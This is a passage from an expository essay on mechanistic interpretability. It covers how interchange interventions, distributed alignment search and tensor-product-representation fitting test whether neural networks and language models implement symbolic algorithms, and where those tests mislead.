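They chose the division after running all the swaps, assigning each description the inputs on which it did well. The 100% accuracy is therefore a result of the selection, and only the 75% and the 88% are findings. As with the faulty chip, excluding the failures isn't enough to define a domain of validity. The division would need a rule that someone could apply before running the swaps, such as "the layer still holds X whenever the expression begins with 'not'". They used all 64 inputs to choose the division, so none are left for testing such a rule.

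### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search only considers rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction allows other maps. More flexible maps might find variables that a network stores in a more complicated way. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without any restriction on the map, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network fits any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states.

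A lookup table can pass this test without ever adding. Suppose a network has memorized the value of (a + b) × c for every input, and its hidden state is an arbitrary code for the input. We can define a map that decodes the input and describes the state by three numbers, a + b, a and c. The state for the input (1, 1, 5) becomes (2, 1, 5). To insert the sum from the input (2, 3, 4), we replace the 2 with a 5, which gives (5, 1, 5). The map turns this back into the hidden state for a = 1, b = 4 and c = 5, and the network looks up that entry and outputs 25. The table passes only because the map did the addition, much as Putnam's map had to contain the automaton's run.

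Sutter and colleagues also tested this by repeating the original distributed alignment search experiments with more flexible maps. They reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights. In the original experiments, the first layer was easier to match to the proposed algorithms than later layers were. This difference disappeared with the more flexible maps. The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, and also fitted the algorithm to the smallest trained models, which cannot do the task.

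Restricting the maps to linear ones, such as rotations, avoids the problem. But the test then assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they do not always. Geiger and colleagues had argued against building this assumption into the theory, preferring to treat each choice of map as a hypothesis that experiments could refute. After the proof, that reply is not enough by itself, because no experiment can refute the algorithm if we can always choose a more complicated map.

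A better reply takes the complexity of the map into account. Sutter and colleagues found that as training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. If a map of a given complexity fits a trained network but no map of the same complexity fits an untrained one, the difference must come from something the trained network has learned. They say, correctly, that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, but this comparison only requires the same limit for both networks, whatever that limit is.

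*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) argues that questions about what a system computes are best approached through generalization and prediction. On this view, a fit becomes explanatory when it lets us predict something we did not use to find it. The map for the lookup table needs a separate entry for every input, so it predicts nothing about inputs that were not used to build it. This test is useful, but a flexible map that had itself learned to add could pass it, so we would still need the comparison with an untrained network.

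### Several descriptions of one network

Even with simple maps, more than one description can pass the test. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logical functions and enumerated the possible explanations of each. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network and a single algorithm could fit different subspaces of it.

Two conflicting descriptions of a network can both pass this kind of test. Take a network that outputs a + b + c, with a hidden layer of three units that hold a, b and c. One description is that by this layer the network has added a and b, and will add c later. To test it, we copy the part of the hidden state along the direction (1, 1, 0) from the run on inputs (2, 3, 4) into the run on (1, 1, 5). The first two units each become 2.5, and the output is 10, as the description predicts, since (2 + 3)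 + 5 = 10. Another description is that the network has added b and c, and will add a later. To test this one, we copy the part along (0, 1, 1) between the same two runs, which changes the last two units to 1.5 and 5.5. The output is 8, again as predicted, since 1 + (3 + 4) = 8. Both descriptions predict the output correctly for every possible swap, although they disagree about the order of the additions and the layer has not added anything yet.

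Another intervention resolves this conflict. If the network had already merged a and b, it would be impossible to replace a alone. But copying only the first unit gives 2 + 1 + 5 = 8, so a is still there separately. The two successful tests established only that one direction controls what a and b contribute together and another controls what b and c contribute together, so it was a mistake to conclude that the network had already added either pair.

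Further tests may not always settle the matter, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict and control the network. That seems reasonable when the descriptions predict the same result for every intervention we might carry out. If their predictions differ for an intervention we haven't tried, we don't yet know how to control the network in that case.

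### From a measured fit to a derivation

A high score gives an estimate of a description's error on inputs and interventions like the ones in the test. Refinement also requires a derivation from the network's weights. The hand-built network for pairs of shapes is simple enough to provide one. In a simplified version, each shape has a number as its code. Let p be the difference between the codes in the first pair and q the difference in the second. The network calculates

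|p − q| − 0.9 (p + q)

and answers that exactly one pair matches if the result is positive.

If both pairs match, the result is zero. If only the second pair matches, q is zero and the result is 0.1p, which is positive. If neither matches and p is the larger difference, the result is 0.1p − 1.9q, which is negative when p is less than 19 times q. So the network follows the pair-by-pair algorithm unless one difference is at least 19 times as large as the other.

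With the codes 1, 2 and 3, the differences are never more than 2 and every swap succeeds. The accuracy is therefore 100%, which doesn't reveal the limit. The network can fail if we add a shape with the code 40. When the first pair is 1 and 40 and the second is 1 and 2, neither pair matches, but the result is 38 − 36 = 2, so the network wrongly outputs that exactly one pair matches. For the three original shapes, the network implements the algorithm, and trying every swap is enough to prove it. For shapes with arbitrary codes, the algorithm holds only within limits, which we can work out from the weights. In that wider domain, the network's equations refine the algorithm.

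This is much harder for a trained network with many weights, but swaps can help. They locate the macro variables, which gives the state map that any derivation needs, and the swaps that fail suggest where the domain ends. Beckers and colleagues also prove a result that allows a derivation in two stages, as with the gas law. One could first simplify the network, perhaps by setting small weights to zero, and then prove that the simpler network fits the description exactly. The description's error is then at most the difference between the two networks' activations multiplied by a factor k, which measures how much the state map can magnify that difference. If the activations differ by at most 0.01 and k is 50, the macro variables are off by at most 0.5. If the description uses whole numbers, rounding would remove any error smaller than 0.5.

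Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for calling a fit explanatory. They call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. They want a continuous chain of causes from input to output. Interchange intervention accuracy falls between the two, because the test alters an intermediate state but compares only the outputs. A description of (a + b) × c could score 100% without showing how the network adds a and b. Matching every layer would show this, but it would require a state map for each layer, and sufficiently flexible maps could make almost any sequence of steps appear to match.

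They also point out that no explanation is best for every purpose. A description that is right 95% of the time may be enough for someone who wants to steer a network roughly, but someone who has to guarantee its behaviour needs to know which inputs make up the other 5%.

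## How closely trained networks match symbolic descriptions

If a symbolic description fits a trained network in 95% of cases, an implementationalist can attribute the other 5% to flaws in the measurement, while a limitivist expects a real mismatch. Much of the recent evidence comes from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which Thomas McCoy, Paul Soulos, Tal Linzen and Smolensky published in August 2026.

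### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

One of the networks in that study reverses lists of letters. Its first half, the *encoder*, reads a list such as Q M Z one letter at a time and ends with a vector of 64 numbers. Its second half, the *decoder*, gets only this vector and has to output Z M Q. The vector must therefore contain the letters and their order in some form.

To find out whether that form is a tensor product representation, McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER, which dates from *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018). It tries to write the network's vector E as

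E ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

Each f is a vector for a letter and each r is a vector for its position. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, as in the earlier example with A and B. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the sum in the same way for every list, since a network may store the same structure in different coordinates. A computer adjusts the values of f, r, W and b until the right-hand side comes as close as possible to the network's vectors for 50,000 lists. The researchers then calculate the right-hand side for new lists, give the decoder the result in place of the network's vector, and count how often it outputs the whole list correctly.

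Unlike distributed alignment search, DISCOVER fits only the vectors, so the outputs are a separate test. The equation is also quite restrictive, and nothing forces a trained network to satisfy it. If positions are counted from the left, for example, the vector for V M Z has to equal the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S.

The researchers have to decide in advance what counts as a position. For the list-reversing networks, counting from the left gave a poor approximation and counting from the right gave a good one. Counting from both ends, which makes the M in Q M Z C both second from the left and third from the right, worked best. McCoy and colleagues trained ten of these networks, and for each one the equation gave the right output on at least 4,999 of the 5,000 test lists (99.98%).

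The same two-way positions worked for four kinds of network, each trained on three tasks: copying lists, reversing them, and taking letters alternately from the two ends. Average accuracy was above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve settings and 0.973 in the other. A scheme that ignores order failed in all twelve. The number of adjustable parameters doesn't explain the success of two-way positions, because lists of up to six letters need only 21 of them, while a scheme that labels each letter by its neighbours has 729 labels and did worse every time.

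The equation's vectors are not identical to the network's, but this alone doesn't make the macro description approximate, any more than small differences in voltage do in a logic gate. If the decoder outputs the right list from either vector, the difference between them has no effect on the macro state. The list-reversing networks therefore look like cases of implementation, as far as 5,000 tests can show. (A network that passes all 5,000 could still fail on up to about 0.06% of similar lists.)

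### The same test on language models

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes a vector for each token in each layer. McCoy and colleagues studied seven language models, starting with the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence. These models process text from left to right, so the full stop's vector is the first that can represent the whole sentence. The researchers trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then gave the decoder vectors from the equation instead. For simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", it reconstructed every test sentence from either kind of vector.

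Because the decoder was a separate network, this doesn't show that the language models themselves use the structure. For a more direct test, the researchers gave one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, six tasks: sums like 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, short Python programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They replaced all the input vectors in all 25 layers, except those for the fixed instructions. They defined the positions for each task by hand, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter of the list x". GPT-OSS then answered about as well as it had with its own vectors. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

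These scores count correct answers, not how often the model gives the same answer with both sets of vectors. GPT-OSS gets 76% of the syllogisms right. If it also gets 76% right with the equation's vectors, it might be right both times on as few as 52% of the questions. An exact description of the model would also have to reproduce its mistakes, and matching scores can't show that the equation does.

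The equation also leaves out intermediate results. It adds up separate contributions, so what the 3 contributes in 7 + −6 × 3 can depend on its position and the operators before it, but not on the values of the other numbers. The substituted vectors therefore contain nothing that corresponds to the product, −18. GPT-OSS still gets nearly as many arithmetic problems right with these vectors, so it can evidently work out the product later from the separate numbers. The experiment tests how the model represents its input and provides little evidence about how it calculates.

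### Editing one part of a vector

If a vector is a sum of parts, one should be able to replace one part and keep the rest. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) introduced a way to do this with DISCOVER. To change Q M Z into Q M U, one subtracts the equation's term for "Z in third place" from the network's vector and adds its term for "U in third place". The decoder should then behave as if it had received Q M U, and in the list-processing networks it nearly always does. Editing GPT-OSS is more complicated because each word also affects the vectors of later tokens, so the researchers have to change all of those vectors in every layer.

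McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, 100 times each, and the edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind succeeded 97.8% of the time. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject succeeded 98% of the time, and moving a whole prepositional phrase succeeded 89% of the time. Most of the kinds they single out as examples did better than average, so some of the others must have done worse.

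They also checked whether these edits move a word to a numbered place in the sentence or to a grammatical position. Take these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, moving "popular" to the librarian takes it from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. In the upper sentence, "popular" ends up describing the object of the verb, while in the lower one it starts out there. The edit for one kind of sentence almost never worked on the other, except in some sentences with relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", where it succeeded between 39% and 61% of the time. The positions in GPT-OSS therefore seem to be mainly grammatical, but partly based on word order.

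### Pairings that the equation has not met

A good fit could be misleading if a network stores a separate, unrelated vector for every pairing of a letter with a position. McCoy and colleagues built such a network, using random vectors for the pairings, and DISCOVER fitted it well. To detect such networks, they left out some pairings when fitting the equation, such as A in first position, C in third and D in fourth.

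They then tested the equation on lists like A M C D Q W. If the network stored pairings separately, the equation could place M, Q and W correctly but could arrange A, C and D, whose pairings were new, only by chance. The chance of getting all three right would be one in six, or 1/n! for n new pairings. The network with random vectors failed this test, and a network they had built as an exact tensor product representation passed it.

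For trained networks, the equation beat the 1/n! baseline in eleven of the twelve list-processing settings when a list contained several new pairings. The exception was one kind of network on the alternating task. The equation also beat the baseline for all seven language models' full stops and for five of GPT-OSS's six tasks, all except arithmetic.

The networks in these experiments were trained on all the pairings, while the equation was fitted to only some of them. Networks often do badly on pairings absent from their training. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. The domain of validity may therefore cover only the pairings, or kinds of pairings, that occurred in a network's training.

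All of these results concern open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with at most 27 billion parameters. The tasks were narrow, with short lists, sentences built from templates, and problems that a simple program could solve perfectly.

### The case for limitivism

McCoy and colleagues take their results as evidence against eliminativism, since the networks developed symbolic structure that nobody had built in. They also reject implementationalism, because DISCOVER's accuracy was usually high but not perfect. They argue that a true symbol system would have responded correctly to every edit, whereas GPT-OSS did so only about 90% of the time.

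Their more interesting argument comes from longer sentences, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". The decoder reconstructed 71% of these sentences without a mistake from the vector for the full stop in GPT-OSS's middle layer. It reconstructed 96% from the equation's vectors, although it had trained only on GPT-OSS's.

The letters A and B, whose vectors were (1, 2) and (3, 1), can show how this might happen. Suppose a network's version of A varies a little from one list to another, so it is sometimes (1.8, 1.7) and occasionally (2.2, 1.4). A decoder that picks the nearest letter would correctly read the first as A but misread the second as B. It would never misread the exact vector (1, 2). McCoy and colleagues think the decoder learned to rely on a symbolic structure that GPT-OSS realizes imperfectly, so it did better when given a clean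 version of that structure.

McCoy and colleagues leave open in which limit networks would become exactly symbolic, but they list more training, larger networks, higher numerical precision, sharper approximations to discrete steps, and less noise as candidates. To show that one of these is the right limit, someone would have to vary it step by step and find that the errors shrink, as one can by lowering the temperature of Smolensky's circuit network. The DISCOVER experiments show that trained networks are close to symbol systems on certain tasks, but they do not show that the networks get closer as any particular factor changes.

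### Whether the shortfall belongs to the network

A poor fit can come from choosing the wrong positions. Someone who had tried only positions counted from the left would have concluded that the list-reversing networks were far from symbolic, but a different scheme fits them almost perfectly. When McCoy and colleagues studied networks that sort letters into alphabetical order, the best scheme they tried reached an average accuracy of only 0.935 for recurrent networks and 0.871 for transformers (the kind of network that most language models are). They say that these networks may have only a rough symbolic structure, or an exact one with positions that nobody thought of.

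The fitting procedure can also cause a poor match. In the test with unseen pairings, the equation has enough adjustable numbers to fit a separate vector to each pairing used in the fit, even if the network doesn't work that way. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty for using more dimensions. On sentences in three language models, accuracy on new pairings was 0.00 for every model without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. The networks were the same both times, so the zeros came entirely from the fitting procedure.

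Editing adds further errors. An edit to GPT-OSS subtracts the equation's estimate of what a word contributed, and any error in the estimate remains in the vector. Moving a relative clause requires this subtraction for many words in many vectors. Even a perfect edit would reproduce GPT-OSS's usual mistakes, because it should make the model behave as it would on the new input. The model's accuracy is 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the other four tasks, which averages between 0.92 and 0.95. If the 31 kinds of edit were spread evenly over the tasks, and nobody had screened out questions that the model gets wrong anyway, 0.903 would be only two to five points below what perfect edits would score.

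The comparison between 0.71 and 0.96 is better evidence, because the same decoder was more accurate with the equation's vectors than with the originals. Something in GPT-OSS's vectors evidently departs from the equation and makes them harder to decode. This may be predictions about what comes next rather than a flaw in the symbols, since GPT-OSS uses the vector for a full stop to predict the next word. GPT-OSS also does not have to reconstruct a sentence from its full stop, because it can still use the vectors for all the words. The decoder's errors on 29% of sentences therefore do not mean that GPT-OSS got those sentences wrong.

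Even a score of 0.71 implies fairly few errors per word. If errors in the twelve words of the sentence about the runner were independent, a network would have to get about 97% of the words right to get 71% of such sentences completely right.

### Telling the explanations apart

When an edit to GPT-OSS fails, the equation or the edit used to probe the network may be faulty. GPT-OSS may also be an imperfect implementation that follows the symbolic rule with unsystematic lapses, like a chip that sometimes makes an error when a stray particle hits it. Or the failure may be a lawful deviation, one we could have predicted from the network's vectors and weights. Refinement requires the deviations to be lawful, but an accuracy of 0.903 is compatible with all three explanations.

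The best check on a probe is to try it on a network built to be exactly symbolic. McCoy and colleagues did this for unseen pairings, and the same could be done for edits, using a network of GPT-OSS's size with equally long inputs. If edits to that network also succeeded only 90% of the time, the probe's errors could account for the failures in GPT-OSS. Varying the probe would also help, because choosing better positions or fitting it to more data should remove the probe's errors but not the network's. Finally, researchers should test GPT-OSS on unedited sentences. If it never attaches an adjective to the wrong noun in those, we learn little about how it normally works from a failed attempt to move the adjective.

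Telling lapses from lawful deviations requires predicting failures on new inputs, because a network with fixed weights and no added randomness will fail again on a repeated input in both cases. Suppose the equation's vectors for "doctor" and "surgeon" overlap a lot, while those for "doctor" and "pirate" hardly overlap. If failures mostly involve words whose vectors overlap a lot, and a rule based on overlap predicts which edits will fail for new words, the deviation is lawful. If the failure rate is about 10% for every kind of word, sentence and position anyone thinks to test, an imperfect implementation is the better description, at least until someone finds a pattern.

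### Counts that get worse with size

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, found deviations with this kind of pattern. They trained small recurrent networks to look at a row of 1 to 20 marks, wait for a signal, produce the same number of marks and stop. The networks never saw a numeral. A simple program for this task counts up before the signal, counts down after it and stops at zero.

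The researchers used distributed alignment search to locate a count in the networks' states and swap it between runs. Suppose a network has processed three of five marks, and they replace its count with an 8 from another run. Two marks remain, so the network should produce ten if it follows the program. A swap counted as a success only if every later output was right. When the marks before and after the signal were of different kinds, a program that counts up and then down matched the networks better than one with two separate counters.

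But the swaps succeeded less often as the numbers got larger and as the gap between the old and new counts grew. In a computer program, replacing a 3 with an 18 is no harder than replacing it with a 4. People show similar effects of size and distance in many tasks with numbers, so this is a good candidate for a lawful deviation.

Even here, the probe may be partly responsible. Small counts come up more often than large ones, because every run that reaches 20 passes through 3 and most runs stop before 20. The search for the right directions was therefore trained on more examples of small numbers, as Grant and colleagues point out, and so were the networks. If someone repeated the search with equal numbers of swaps for every count and the large counts still did worse, the probe's training data would no longer be a plausible explanation.

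The choice of probe made a large difference elsewhere in the study. In one network with 20 units, two units seemed to track the count closely, but swapping both succeeded only 40% of the time, compared with 83% for swapping a single well-chosen direction across all 20 units. When the marks before and after the signal were identical, rotations gave poor results for one of the two types of recurrent network. Even a program that the researchers wrote after inspecting the network's states reached only 58%. More flexible linear maps, which allow the directions for two variables to overlap, raised the score above 95%. But they did so for both the program that counts up and down and the one with two counters, because the single count is the difference between the two counters. Grant and colleagues did not conclude from this that these networks contain a single count.

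Wider networks in the study matched the program better, while further training made little difference once a network had mastered the task. One possible reason is that random directions overlap less in a larger space, typically by about 0.22 with 20 units and 0.09 with 128. The results favour size over training as the relevant limit, but they cover only one simple task, and the better match may also be partly due to the search having more directions to work with in a wider network.

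Two-layer transformers learned the same task without storing a count. At each step, they recomputed the answer from all the earlier marks. A program with a running count predicts these networks' outputs correctly but includes a variable that they don't have.

### Variables that keep traces of words

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model, Llama3-70B, on a task that seems to need variables. The model sees two examples of a pattern, such as "cat dog cat" and "sun hat sun", followed by "pen cup". The pattern is ABA, so the right answer is "pen", whereas for ABB it would be "cup". The researchers picked the words at random, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. Llama3-70B answered 95% of these problems correctly, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random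 between the two words.

They traced this ability to certain *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. By their account, heads in the early layers label each word as an A or a B according to which words match. Heads in the middle layers predict whether an A or a B comes next, and later heads look up the word that letter stands for in the current example.

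To test this, they used pairs of prompts in which the same word has different labels. In "cat dog cat" the last word is an A, and in "dog cat cat" it is a B. They copied a head's output from a prompt of the second kind into one of the first. If the head carries only the word, the prediction should not change, because the word is "cat" both times. If it carries the label, the prediction should shift from "pen" towards "cup", and for a small number of heads it did. As they disabled more of those heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to almost nothing. Disabling other heads in the same layers had that effect only when hardly any heads were left.

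However, the labels were not completely abstract, because the outputs of the early and middle heads still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model carries out their three steps only approximately. They suggested that this information about words may help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

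If so, this would be a lawful deviation, and we should be able to predict from the traces which 5% of problems the model gets wrong. Their experiments couldn't show this, because they copied outputs only between prompts that the model had answered correctly, and used just 20 of them. They also measured how far the model's preference shifted, not how often it gave the answer expected from the labels. The results are good evidence that the heads carry something like variables, but they don't give an error rate for the symbolic description.

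### Arithmetic by partial rules

DISCOVER did worst with GPT-OSS on arithmetic. Arithmetic had the largest gap in accuracy and was the only task where the equation handled unseen pairings no better than the baseline. The probe may be one reason. The researchers left out three of the ten digits in each position, so the equation had only seven to learn from, compared with dozens of nouns for sentences.

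Even if the numbers have exact symbolic representations, the model may not use a general procedure to add and multiply them. Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), argued that language models do arithmetic by combining many partial heuristics. In an invented example, a model adds 7 and 6. One group of units might favour answers from 10 to 16 whenever both numbers are between 5 and 8. Another might favour odd answers whenever exactly one of the numbers is odd. A third might track remainders after division by 3 and, within that range, favour 10, 13 and 16. Only 13 satisfies all three rules.

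This is compatible with the DISCOVER results, because the heuristics could take their input from a tensor product representation of the numbers. But the rules of addition would then describe the model only where the heuristics cover every case, and its mistakes would show this. If the heuristic about size were missing for some pairs of numbers, the other two would allow any answer that differs from the right one by a multiple of 6. When the right answer is 13, the model would then answer 7 or 19 more often than 12 or 14. Someone who knew the heuristics could predict this before running the model, but the rules of addition alone would give no reason to expect it.
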